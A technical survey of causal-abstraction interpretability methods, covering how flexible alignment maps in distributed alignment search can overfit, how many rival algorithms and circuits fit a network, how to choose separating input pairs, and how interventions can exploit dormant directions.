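3. List the swaps. There are 16 combinations of base and source. In four of them the base and source are the same input, so the swap changes nothing. The other 12 produce mixed pairs such as (4, 1), which no input produces, so we are still free to decide which activations they stand for.
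4. For each mixed pair, work out the algorithm's answer and pick an unused activation vector that makes the network give it. The pair (4, 1) takes a = 1 from the source and b = 0 from the base, so the answer is 1, and we can let φ⁻¹(4, 1) be (0.9, 0.3). The pair (3, 2) takes a = 1 and b = 1, so the answer is 0, and (0.2, 0.7) will do.
5. Extend φ to the rest of the plane so that it is reversible everywhere.

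Step 4 always has enough vectors because networks are continuous. If one activation vector clearly produces an answer, so do all vectors in a small region around it, and that region contains more points than any list of inputs. In a deeper network, the proof repeats these steps layer by layer and uses the spare coordinates to carry the values of earlier variables forward.

The finished alignment gets all 16 swaps right, so its IIA is 1. But we compared a with b ourselves in step 4, when we filled in the table. The only fact we used about the network is that a large h1 gives 1 and a small one gives 0.

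A rotation cannot do this. Suppose V occupies the direction (cos θ, sin θ), and take the base (0, 0) and the source (1, 1). The algorithm predicts an output of 1 for this swap. The two inputs' activations differ only in h2, so the swap adds cos θ × sin θ to h1. This product never exceeds 0.5, but the network outputs 1 only when h1 is above 0.5. The best rotation gets 10 of the 16 swaps right, while a rotation with no effect gets 8.

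Zaghw and colleagues showed that a nonlinear transformation is harmless as long as it stays within a variable's own block. But each new coordinate of the constructed map depends on the whole activation vector, including parts unrelated to the variable.

### Training the maps on hierarchical equality

A proof that a map exists does not show that gradient descent can find it, or that it will work on new inputs. The constructed map is a lookup table with an entry for every pair of inputs, which Sutter and colleagues describe as a form of extreme overfitting. Their experiments tested whether training in practice comes close to such a map.

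They began with the hierarchical equality task and the three algorithms from the original DAS experiments. Each object was a list of four random numbers. The network had three layers of 16 neurons and was more than 99 percent accurate. They trained each alignment map on 1.28 million interventions and measured its IIA on 10,000 new ones. The non-linear map was a ten-layer RevNet.

The identity map generally did worst. Linear maps reproduced the earlier pattern, in which both algorithms based on equality did well in the earlier layers but dropped sharply in the third. We might conclude that the network computes the equalities early and has merged them into an answer by the end. With the RevNet, however, both algorithms scored close to 100 percent in every layer, so the scores no longer showed where the network held the equalities.

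The researchers then aligned the algorithm that computes both equalities with a network that had random weights. At the first layer, the best of five runs with the most complex map exceeded 80 percent, compared with a baseline of about 50 percent. As they trained the network, simpler maps came to perform about as well.

Accuracy for the algorithm that stores the identity of x1 stayed near 50 percent with all three maps, which seems to contradict the theorem. The researchers found no collisions among 1.28 million inputs, even after repeating the check with ten random seeds, so collisions are an unlikely explanation. The RevNet may instead have been too small to memorise the full training set. It never got above 55 percent even on the interventions it had trained on, but when it was trained on only 1,000 interventions, it got more than 99 percent of them right.

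The distances between activations suggest why the large table was so hard. The researchers compared 1.28 million inputs with a random 10,000 of them and recorded the smallest distance for several kinds of pair.

| | Pairs with the same output | Pairs with different outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.085 | 0.17 |
| Layer 1 | 0.00057 | 0.024 |
| Layer 3 | 0.00033 | 0.089 |

By the third layer, the closest pair with different outputs is about 270 times as far apart as the closest pair with the same output. The network's activations still encode the identity of x1, but in differences so small that a map has to magnify them enormously. The researchers found some alignment with this algorithm during the first half of training, mostly in the third layer, but it faded later. That would make sense if the network gradually discards information it doesn't need. The score near 50 percent is therefore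 evidence about the network, but only relative to a RevNet of this size.

### Indirect object identification in untrained models

Toy networks might be unusually easy to align, so Sutter and colleagues also tested models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints from many stages of training. The task was indirect object identification, and the algorithm's one variable was again the position of the repeated name. They reserved half of the middle layer's activation space for this variable and trained each map on a million interventions, twice over.

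Only the two larger models learned the task, yet the RevNet reached an IIA of 100 percent on randomly initialised models of all four sizes. It did somewhat worse on the 31 and 70 million parameter models after full training. The researchers suggest that the activations of small models may become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which would make the names harder to recover.

They repeated the search at successive stages of training for the 410-million-parameter model, which starts to learn the task at about step 3,000. A RevNet with eight layers got a nearly perfect score at every step, including step 0. One with four layers did almost as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000, when the model may have been relying on word frequency and mostly ignoring context. RevNets with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. Linear maps came close only in the fully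 trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model's accuracy did.

The IIA of the eight-layer map is nearly the same throughout training, so we can't use it to tell when the model learned the task. The size of the smallest map that works is more informative, since it shrinks as the model improves.

The searches were not very reliable. When the researchers repeated the experiment on five versions of the model trained from different random seeds, they failed to find a good alignment for one version even though it could do the task. They attribute this failure to poor training of the map. In the untrained 31 million parameter model, the loss stayed flat from step 4,000 to step 6,000 and then fell suddenly, so anyone who had stopped at step 6,000 would have concluded that no alignment existed.

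### New names and new objects

In the main experiment, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used completely different names for training and testing, they could no longer align the untrained model, even with a complex map. On the trained model, the RevNet still scored 100 percent and the linear map's score stayed reasonably high.

This is good evidence that the two perfect scores had different causes. In the untrained model, the map apparently learned what to do with each particular name. In the trained model, it must have used something the model represents the same way for different names, such as their order of appearance.

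But testing on new names would not have caught every false alignment. The objects in the equality task are lists of random numbers, so almost every object in the test set was new. The RevNet couldn't have memorised them, yet it still exceeded 80 percent on an untrained network. The random layer probably preserved enough of each object for the RevNet to learn to compare them itself. A map that has learned the algorithm can generalise to new inputs even if the network hasn't learned it.

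### How a network that fails the task can pass

The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, yet in these experiments even networks with random weights passed. The four-input example shows why this is possible. The network's accuracy matters only for the four swaps in which base and source are the same input, because the map must then return the original activations. In the other 12 swaps, we choose the activations ourselves. A network that got every input wrong could still get those 12 right, for an IIA of 75 percent.

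With n equally likely inputs, only one swap in n uses the same input as base and source. For 1,000 inputs, a network that fails the task could therefore still reach an IIA of 99.9 percent, provided it can produce each answer from some activation vector. An exact theorem requires the assumption that the network solves the task, but this assumption hardly affects the score researchers report.

Checking that the network can do the task without intervention would rule out the untrained models and the two smallest trained ones. It doesn't help decide which of two algorithms a competent network uses.

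### Networks trained to follow a known algorithm

Sutter and colleagues tested that case with a task on six objects, where the correct answer is

(x1 == x2 and x3 == x4) or (x3 == x4 and x5 == x6)

One algorithm, And-Or-And, computes the two bracketed conditions and then checks whether either is true. The other, And-Or, computes whether x3 equals x4 and whether at least one of the other pairs matches, then checks whether both are true. The two algorithms always give the same answer because of the distributive law of logic.

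The researchers trained some networks to use one algorithm in particular. They assigned each of its variables to 12 of the 24 neurons in the second layer, then adjusted the network's weights until swapping those neurons had the effects that the algorithm predicts. Afterwards they froze the weights and searched for both algorithms. These are the approximate results at the second layer:

| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Algorithm tested | Linear map | RevNet |
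|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | And-Or-And | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| And-Or-And | And-Or | 0.75 | Close to 1.00 |
| And-Or | And-Or | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| And-Or | And-Or-And | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Using the linear map identified the right algorithm both times, while using the RevNet did not distinguish between the algorithms. This is stronger evidence against flexible maps than the results on untrained networks, because these networks solve the task almost perfectly and we know how they were built to do it.

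It is weaker evidence in favour of linear maps, because the training procedure placed each variable in its own neurons, so a linear alignment was bound to exist. If a network stored the same variables in a curved shape, the linear map might have missed the right algorithm too.

### What a linear map assumes

The theorem does not apply to linear maps because they leave little to choose. Once we fix a subspace, the swap formula determines where every combination of base and source ends up, so we cannot pick a convenient destination for each one. In a layer of 16 neurons, a rotation has 120 free parameters, and the same 120 must fit all 1.28 million training interventions.

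In larger models, the restriction still leaves many free parameters. A k-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional space has k(n − k) of them, which is 32,704 for 8 dimensions out of 4,096 but about 4.2 million for 2,048 dimensions. A large subspace has enough parameters to overfit a few thousand training examples, although every swap still has to follow the same formula.

In some of the Pythia experiments, a linear map's IIA was higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. Sutter and colleagues take this as a sign that linear maps, too, may partly learn the task. A swap can move the activations to a point the model never reaches by itself, but from which it happens to give the right answer.

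Even if overfitting is not a problem, restricting the search to linear maps is justified only if the network stores the variable linearly. A high IIA from a linear map is some evidence that it does, but a low IIA is ambiguous, as it was in the search for a carry. We also can't use DAS to find out how often networks store variables non-linearly, because it would miss those variables.

The evidence is fairly favourable to linear maps for language models. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. The clear exceptions came from small networks trained on artificial tasks. But most searches had used linear methods, so we would partly expect this result even if large models did store some variables non-linearly. Neuroscientists also disagree about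 whether the linear maps they fit between brain activity and computational models are too permissive or too restrictive.

Results from vision models suggest that the right amount of flexibility may depend on how a model was trained. In *Beyond Decodability*, Uselis et al. (2025) found that a linear classifier could often read a feature from models trained from scratch, even though their representations were not sums of separate parts for each feature. That additive structure appeared only when the training data were very diverse. A successful linear readout is therefore not enough to justify a linear alignment, which must replace one variable without changing the others.

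### The earlier dispute about probes

Interpretability researchers had a very similar argument about probes a few years earlier. A probe is a classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. If a simple probe succeeds, the network probably represents the property in an accessible form, but if only a complex probe succeeds, the probe may be computing the property itself. A sufficiently powerful probe could do this from any activations that still identify the input, and the results on collisions suggest that nearly all activations do.

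A probe shows only that information is present, while an intervention can show that the network uses it. But an alignment map has more influence than a probe, because it both reads the variable from the activations and writes the new activations that the rest of the network receives. In the four-input example, the map introduced the algorithm when it wrote those activations.

Sutter and colleagues list several remedies from the probing literature, none of which settled the dispute:

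- Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels and discounting its score accordingly. Arora and colleagues have since applied this to causal abstraction.
- Pimentel and colleagues proposed reporting accuracy at every level of complexity, instead of choosing one probe.
- Voita and Titov used description length, which counts how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. A probe that needs many examples before it works well makes the message longer.
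- Burns and colleagues trained probes without labels, so that they had no labels to memorise.

Some of these carry over to alignment maps more easily than others. Training without labels has no obvious counterpart, since DAS needs the algorithm's output as its target. Reporting accuracy against complexity is straightforward, and the Pythia experiment with RevNets of different depths is already an example. To compare two rival algorithms, we could plot each one's IIA against the map's depth and see which rises first. In the networks trained on a known algorithm, the correct one scored higher with linear maps but the gap closed with the RevNet, so a score from only the simplest or only the most flexible map would have been misleading.

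There is still no principled way to decide how much added complexity a given gain in IIA justifies. If a rotation scores 0.85 and a RevNet with two layers scores 0.99, the variable's representation may be slightly curved, or the RevNet may be performing part of the computation attributed to the network. The number of layers is also a crude measure of complexity, because a wide RevNet with one layer could be more flexible than a narrow one with four. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, using linear maps if there is independent reason to think the features are linear and otherwise examining the trade-off between complexity and IIA.

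### Limits in later work

Most researchers have kept to linear maps. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) restricts DAS to linear reversible maps, and the arithmetic study by Feucht and colleagues uses a small number of orthogonal directions. A map into such a small subspace is much less able to learn the task by itself.

*Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* responds directly to the theorem by proposing that researchers take candidate algorithms from linguistic theory, such as rules of vowel harmony, which make the vowels within a word resemble one another. This would stop researchers from testing arbitrary algorithms until one fits, but a flexible map could still fit the chosen rule to a network that doesn't use it, because the theorem applies to well-motivated algorithms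 too.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) instead limits the map to linear maps of bounded norm, which can stretch activations only up to a fixed factor. Orthogonal maps satisfy any such bound of at least 1, since they preserve all lengths. A limit on stretching could constrain non-linear maps more. In the third layer of the equality network, the identity of x1 survived only as differences of about 0.0003, which would have been hard to use for a map that could not magnify them much. But the limit would not prevent a map from learning to compare objects that are well separated in an untrained layer.

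## Listing rival algorithms and locations, and separating them

Keeping the alignment map simple prevents it from performing the computation attributed to the network, but a network can still match several algorithms, or match one algorithm in several places. Nobody knows how many matches most networks have, because there are too many candidates to test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) therefore trained networks small enough to test the candidates one by one.

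### Two ways to search, and what counts as a rival

A mechanistic explanation specifies an algorithm and a location, and researchers may look for either first. Some start by finding a circuit, a subset of the neurons and connections that still gives the network's answers after we remove everything else, and then work out what each part computes. The study of indirect object identification in GPT-2 small roughly followed this approach. Others write down an algorithm first and then search the activations for its variables, as in DAS.

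Two explanations can differ without conflicting, for example if one is more detailed. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A search strategy fails to identify the explanation if two incompatible explanations pass its tests.

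### Every explanation of an XOR network

Their first example is a network that computes XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons, and one output.

For the circuit-first strategy, Méloux and colleagues tested every subnetwork and kept those that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then went through each circuit layer by layer, listing the logic gates each neuron could represent given the gates already assigned to earlier neurons. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

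One circuit from another XOR network helps explain why there are so many interpretations. Both of its first-layer neurons have a high activation when both inputs are 0, a medium one when exactly one input is 1, and a low one when both are 1. To treat such a neuron as a True/False variable, we have to choose a threshold. The neuron computes "not both" if the threshold is between low and medium, and "neither" if it is between medium and high. We can read the first neuron as "not both" and the second as "neither", or the other way round, and each choice leads to 12 consistent interpretations of the whole circuit.

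This test only compares activations on ordinary inputs, so it is weaker than an intervention. The algorithm-first search used interchange interventions. For two hand-picked algorithms, Méloux and colleagues tried every group of neurons as a location for each variable. They found 159 minimal mappings with an IIA of 1, not counting redundant versions of the same mapping. Both algorithms had perfect mappings.

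In the other XOR network, they tested all 56 XOR formulas up to a certain depth, and four of them passed.

| Formula | Perfect mappings |
|---|---|
| NOT (a AND b) AND (a OR b) | 2 |
| NOT ((a AND b) OR NOT (a OR b)) | 2 |
| NOT ((a AND b) OR NOT (a OR b)) AND (a OR b) | 4 |
| NOT (((a AND b) OR NOT (a OR b)) OR NOT (a OR b)) | 4 |

Six of these 12 mappings are relabelled copies of the other six. The first two formulas occupy the same neurons and have the same variables, except that True and False are exchanged. The same is true of the last two. Of the six distinct mappings, four belong to an algorithm that computes XOR and then needlessly checks a OR b again. The other two belong to the short algorithm and differ only in which of two first-layer neurons carries a OR b. So in this network the most serious ambiguity is about location.

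*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* points out that adding a variable that never affects the output turns any causal model into another, equally faithful one. Without a rule against this, every network has infinitely many explanations, so anyone counting rivals has to exclude these trivial ones first.

### What makes the number of rivals grow or shrink

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many networks with two hidden layers of two to five neurons. As layer size increased from two to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700 and the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. These medians exclude the networks that had no valid explanation. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

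The numbers fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates. One likely reason is that a network that learns more tasks has fewer spare neurons. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which learn very many tasks, but they are also far wider than five neurons, so they may still have many to spare.

Networks trained to a very low loss matched slightly fewer algorithms, but the number of mappings per algorithm did not change significantly. Noise in the training inputs did not significantly affect the algorithm-first results. Even some untrained networks that computed a gate by chance had several explanations.

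The largest network in the study distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. It had two layers of 128 neurons followed by a much narrower part, and Méloux and colleagues could search only the narrow part. They found 3,209 circuits there that reproduced its output. Attaching any of these to the complete first part gives a circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits.

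These are toy networks, so we can't infer from the results how many explanations a typical variable in a language model has. The search considered only groups of neurons, but allowing rotations as well would not reduce the number of mappings that pass, because every group of neurons is also a linear subspace that DAS could in principle return. However, a list of every mapping that passes doesn't show how often gradient descent would find each one.

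### Rival circuits in language models

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can find one circuit and then search for another that avoids it. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this in GPT-2 by adding a penalty for reusing edges, the connections between attention heads and other components. For indirect object identification, it found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both chose the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, whereas two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

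In 20 such searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Those 11 edges alone produce the right name more than 90 percent of the time, and just three of them do so 86.7 percent of the time. The shared edges apparently account for much of the circuits' accuracy, so the small overlap is weaker evidence against a single mechanism than it looks.

Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges are not essential, since the full model keeps at least 99.8 percent accuracy after losing any one of them. However, losing any two reduces it to about 31 percent. When they removed all three from the circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3 percent. When they excluded the three edges from the search, they found good circuits for each of the two name orders, but none with an accuracy above 80 percent for both orders together. Whether GPT-2 has a common core for this task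 therefore depends on whether we count it as one task or two.

Circuits with different edges can also implement the same algorithm. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, in which the model sees A B C D, later sees A B C, and must continue with D. They varied how common the tokens were. The circuits looked specialised for rare or common tokens, but edges found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges that most conditions shared recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Activations were also interchangeable between rare and common tokens. To check that these tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to use two different rules, and the tests distinguished the two.

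*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, found that its rival circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Low overlap alone therefore can't show whether two circuits are competing explanations, so we also have to test whether one works where the other does.

Exhaustive search is possible even in a language model if the group of neurons is small enough. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. Yavuz selected 12 neurons per question and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about the main character. The models then usually preferred Simba. Testing all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons showed that, for this question, as few as four were enough to make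 one model prefer Simba.

Across three models, the full group changed the preferred answer for 28 combinations of model and question. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only a small preference for the right answer, but in 4 of the 13 others. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the exact numbers should be read with caution. The pattern makes sense, though, because many different small changes can be enough when a model is already close to changing its answer. Activations from unrelated questions also weakened the right answer considerably, so some of these subsets may disrupt "Scar" without storing "Simba".

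### Choosing inputs on which two algorithms disagree

To separate two algorithms that always give the same answers, we need pairs of base and source inputs for which they predict different outputs after a swap. Consider

(a AND b) OR c

and

(a OR c) AND (b OR c)

These are equal for all values of a, b and c. The first algorithm stores a AND b as an intermediate variable, while the second stores a OR c and b OR c. The table shows the output that each swap should produce, with 1 for True and 0 for False.

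| Base a, b, c | Source a, b, c | Base output | Source output | After copying a AND b | After copying a OR c | After copying b OR c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first pair doesn't separate the variables because every swap gives 1. The second separates a AND b from the other two variables, but patching the whole state would also give 1, the source's output. The third singles out a OR c.

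The last pair is the best test of a AND b. In the base, a AND b is True and c is False, and in the source these values are reversed. Neither input produces a 0 by itself, but copying a AND b from the source leaves both a AND b and c False, so the output should become 0. In the other algorithm, a OR c and b OR c are True for both inputs, so copying either changes nothing.

Such pairs are rare. There are 64 combinations of base and source, and a AND b makes the same prediction as a OR c on 44 of them. If we tested for a AND b with all 64, a subspace that carried a OR c would reach an IIA of 0.69, and an alignment with no effect would reach 0.81. Only three of the 64 pairs separate a AND b from both rival variables, from whole-state patching and from having no effect. All three have the same base as the last row. A researcher who draws inputs at random should report the IIA on these pairs separately,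 because they barely affect the average over all pairs.

Pairs that use the same input as base and source are the least informative. IIA on these pairs is just the network's ordinary accuracy, as Geiger and colleagues note in their general theory of causal abstraction, so it is the same for both algorithms.

A single failed swap disproves an exact match, but only for the alignment being tested. Geiger and colleagues made this point with their two-neuron network, where another rotation succeeded. A network may also still implement the algorithm at another site.

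A subspace might also store a and b separately, and no choice of pairs can exclude this rival, because copying the subspace has exactly the same effect as copying a AND b. This happened in BERT, where the subspace for a relation between two words turned out to hold the words themselves. One can find out by searching inside the subspace for a alone.

Rival algorithms are easier to separate on tasks with more possible answers. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) studies sums of three numbers, X, Y and Z. Take 4 + 2 + 8 as the base and 3 + 9 + 7 as the source. Copying X + Y from the source into the base gives 12 + 8 = 20, and copying Y + Z gives 4 + 16 = 20, so this pair can't separate the two. If the source is 3 + 9 + 5 instead, copying X + Y still gives 20, but copying Y + Z gives 4 + 14 = 18 and copying X + Z gives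 8 + 2 = 10. Patching the whole state gives 17 and a swap with no effect gives 14, so this pair separates all five possibilities.

Since the choice of pairs largely determines what a test measures, Mueller and colleagues fix the counterfactual inputs for every task in their benchmark. Careful pairing seems to matter more for ruling out a rival than for finding a variable. In a multiple-choice experiment with no second algorithm to exclude, *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) located a variable with 90.84 percent accuracy using random pairs from a larger pool of prompts, and 91.40 percent using curated pairs and their correct answers.

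### Letting different inputs follow different algorithms

Sometimes none of the candidate algorithms fits very well. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, and used DAS to look for the numbers and their partial sums in each layer. Up to layer 4, they could find all three numbers separately, and at layer 11 they could find only the complete sum. In between, the IIA scores changed gradually. Of the partial sums, X + Y had the highest IIA, probably because the model processes text from left to right and has no access to Z when it processes Y.

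An algorithm with the complete sum as its only variable passed at every layer. This is trivial, because any way of adding three numbers produces the total. Pîslar and colleagues therefore measure both faithfulness, which is the IIA, and strength, which is the share of inputs they can assign to an algorithm with a non-trivial intermediate variable. Someone who makes no claim about how the model adds can have perfect faithfulness but zero strength.

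To increase strength without losing faithfulness, they combine algorithms. For example, a combined algorithm might compute X + Y first when X is at most 3, compute Y + Z first when X is between 4 and 6, and use only the total when X is larger. They decide which inputs each algorithm handles using the results of swaps between all 1,000 possible inputs. For each algorithm, they rank the inputs by how often their swaps succeed and add them to a group in that order, as long as the group's IIA stays above a chosen threshold. The algorithm with the largest group keeps those inputs, and they repeat the process on the rest.

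They also tried this on a logic task with 64 possible inputs, where the model could evaluate an expression directly or rewrite it with De Morgan's laws, which turn NOT (x AND y) into (NOT x) OR (NOT y). When they required a perfect IIA, the single variables in their examples covered at most half of the inputs, while some combinations of variables covered 75 or 88 percent. At a threshold of 0.8, every candidate covered all the inputs, so an IIA of 0.8 on this task is no reason to prefer one candidate over another.

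A combination of algorithms describes the model more accurately, but it is also easier to fit. Each new group of inputs is another chance to find an algorithm that happens to work there, and the same swaps are used both to choose the groups and to score them. A division into small and large numbers would be plausible, but an arbitrary list of inputs might just be the cases where an algorithm succeeded by chance.

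### Using failed swaps to find a missing variable

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, turned this idea into a way of repairing an algorithm that only partly fits. It has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that a failed swap counts against the algorithm and not against the network's ability to do the task.
2. Find an alignment with DAS or another method.
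3. Draw a graph with a node for each input, and link two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted output. This is the interchangeability graph. Then look for large groups of inputs in which at least 98 percent of the possible links exist.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. If it succeeds, the groups probably reflect a real distinction and not just chance.

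Finding the largest fully linked group is infeasible for big graphs, so Li and colleagues start from each of the ten inputs with the most links, add one input at a time, and keep the largest group they find. Another search procedure might divide the inputs differently.

In their main example, GPT-2 small receives six symbols and must compute the logical expression from the table above, (a AND b) OR c. Here a and b are each true when two particular symbols differ, and c is true when two others match. They trained the model only on the final answers, so it could have learned either algorithm.

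Li and colleagues began with a deliberately incomplete algorithm whose only variable was the answer. At one site in layer 7, DAS aligned this variable with an IIA of about 0.78. The interchangeability graph had two dense groups, one where a AND b was always False and one where it was always True. When a AND b is False, the answer is c, so the site apparently carried c and not the complete answer.

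If a, b and c are each True half the time and the site carries only c, a swap fails when c is False in the source and the base and source have different values of a AND b. This happens with probability 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16, so the expected IIA is 0.81, close to the observed 0.78.

The missing variable was therefore a AND b. When Li and colleagues added it to the algorithm, DAS found a nearly perfect alignment at a later token position in the same layer and a partial one in layer 5. Repeating the analysis there gave a group in which a was always False, so they split a AND b into a and b. After two rounds they had reconstructed (a AND b) OR c, and they concluded that GPT-2 uses this algorithm rather than (a OR c) AND (b OR c).

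The evidence for a AND b is good. The alignment used only one dimension, which leaves little room to store a and b separately. A subspace carrying a OR c would fail on pairs like the last one in the table. But the reported searches covered only a, b, c, and a AND b, so the model might still compute a OR c or b OR c somewhere else.

The method improves the algorithm we start with and does not choose among all possible algorithms. The groups show which distinction the current algorithm lacks, but the researcher has to decide how to add it. Li and colleagues describe their approach as a structured search for a program within a given task and hypothesis. Two researchers who start with different algorithms could end up with different repaired algorithms. To tell these apart, they would need pairs of inputs for which the two algorithms give different results.

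### Entity binding and factual recall

In pretrained models, the method was better at showing where an algorithm fails than at finding a replacement. Li and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", then asked who filled a particular container. The proposed algorithm finds the right statement's position in the list, then retrieves the name there. At layer 15, the graph had only 24 percent of its possible links.

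The algorithm worked well when the question concerned one of the first three statements or the last one, and poorly for the six in between. Earlier researchers had noticed the same pattern by checking each position by hand. When Li and colleagues used position to predict which new inputs the algorithm would fit, the IIA for those inputs was 90 percent. A classifier using features from a sparse autoencoder raised it to 98 percent. The improvement suggests that something besides position matters, but it doesn't show how the model handles the middle of the list.

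In the factual recall experiment, Li and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B which language people speak in various cities. They trained a variant of DAS to change the language without affecting other facts about the city, such as its continent or time zone. The IIA on new inputs was only 14.3 percent, but the graph contained two dense groups, one of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98 percent.

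These high scores mean very little. If the base and source cities are both English-speaking, the swap should leave the answer unchanged, so an alignment with no effect would also pass. The alignment failed on most swaps between cities with different languages, and only those swaps test whether it carries the language. A high IIA for a group is informative only if the correct answers within the group vary, as they did in the logic task for inputs where a AND b is False.

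### Limiting the candidates in advance

Another approach is to start with fewer candidates, for example by preferring the simplest algorithm or the smallest circuit. Méloux and colleagues found that this preference did not single out one explanation in their networks. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

Theory from another field, such as linguistics, can shorten the list of rival algorithms. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Salhan and Voudouris) gives an example from Turkish, where n changes to ŋ, the last sound in "sing", before g but not before d. So "sen" plus "ge" becomes "seŋge", while "sen" plus "de" stays "sende". If a model has an internal variable for this rule, switching it off should produce "senge", and switching it on in the wrong place should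 produce "seŋde". Neither change should affect "kitapta", where the rule does not apply.

These predictions are useful because they specify wrong answers that an unrelated algorithm would be unlikely to produce. Salhan and Voudouris propose the experiment but report no results.

Even a well-supported theory can leave out the algorithm a network uses. A researcher guided by how calendars work would probably look for arithmetic on a circle, and might never test for the ordinary addition that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama.

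## Checking whether an intervention uses a pathway that is normally inactive

With well-chosen inputs, a researcher can show that a swap has the effects that one algorithm predicts and its rivals don't. But the swap may produce those effects abnormally, by putting the network into a state that no input would produce and that happens to make the later layers give the right answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen in a network with three hidden neurons, then looks for it in GPT-2 small.

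### A network with three hidden neurons

The network takes a number x and outputs the same number. Its hidden neurons hold (x, 0, x), and the output adds them up with the weights 0, 2 and 1:

0 · x + 2 · 0 + 1 · x = x

The first neuron varies with the input, but it doesn't affect the output because its weight is 0. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like this causally disconnected. The second neuron is dormant. Its weight is 2, so changing its value would change the output, but its value is 0 for every input. The third neuron carries the input to the output.

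If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). A successful swap makes the network output 5. Swapping along (0, 0, 1), the third neuron, gives the state (1, 0, 5) and the output 5.

We now swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two neurons and leaves out the third. The source minus the base is (4, 0, 4), which has a component of 4/√2 along this direction. The swap therefore adds 4/√2 times the direction, or (2, 2, 0), to the base. This gives (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 · 1 = 5.

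Both swaps pass, but in the second one the third neuron still holds the base's value of 1, and the missing 4 comes from a dormant neuron, which is 0 in every normal run. The inputs differed along the disconnected neuron, and the swap wrote part of that difference into the dormant neuron.

### Every direction that passes

The published debate about this network considers only a few directions. We can derive the complete set ourselves in a few lines.

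Let d = (d1, d2, d3) be any direction of length one. For a base x and a source x', the difference between the hidden states is (x' − x)(1, 0, 1), and its component along d is (x' − x)(d1 + d3). The swap adds this much of d to the base. Each unit of d changes the output by 2d2 + d3, so the new output is

x + (x' − x)(d1 + d3)(2d2 + d3)

This equals x' for all inputs exactly when

(2d2 + d3)(d1 + d3) = 1

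This equation and the requirement that d has length one put two conditions on the three components of d, so the solutions form a curve. We can find points on it by choosing d1 and d2, setting d3 = (d1 − d2)²/(d1 + 2d2), and rescaling d to length one. For example, d1 = 2 and d2 = 1 give (8, 4, 1)/9. The table shows five solutions for the same two inputs.

| Direction | State after the swap | Output |
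|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| (8, 4, 1)/9 | (4.56, 1.78, 1.44) | 5 |
| (0, 2, 1)/√5 | (1, 1.6, 1.8) | 5 |
| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The condition no longer depends on x or x', so no choice of base and source can distinguish these directions. DAS would return whichever one its starting point led to, and that direction would have perfect IIA.

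The solution becomes unique if we also require every patched state to be one that the network produces for some input. Such states have the form (t, 0, t). The swap adds a multiple of d to a state of this form, so d2 must be 0 and d1 must equal d3. This leaves only ±(1, 0, 1)/√2, and both signs give the same swap.

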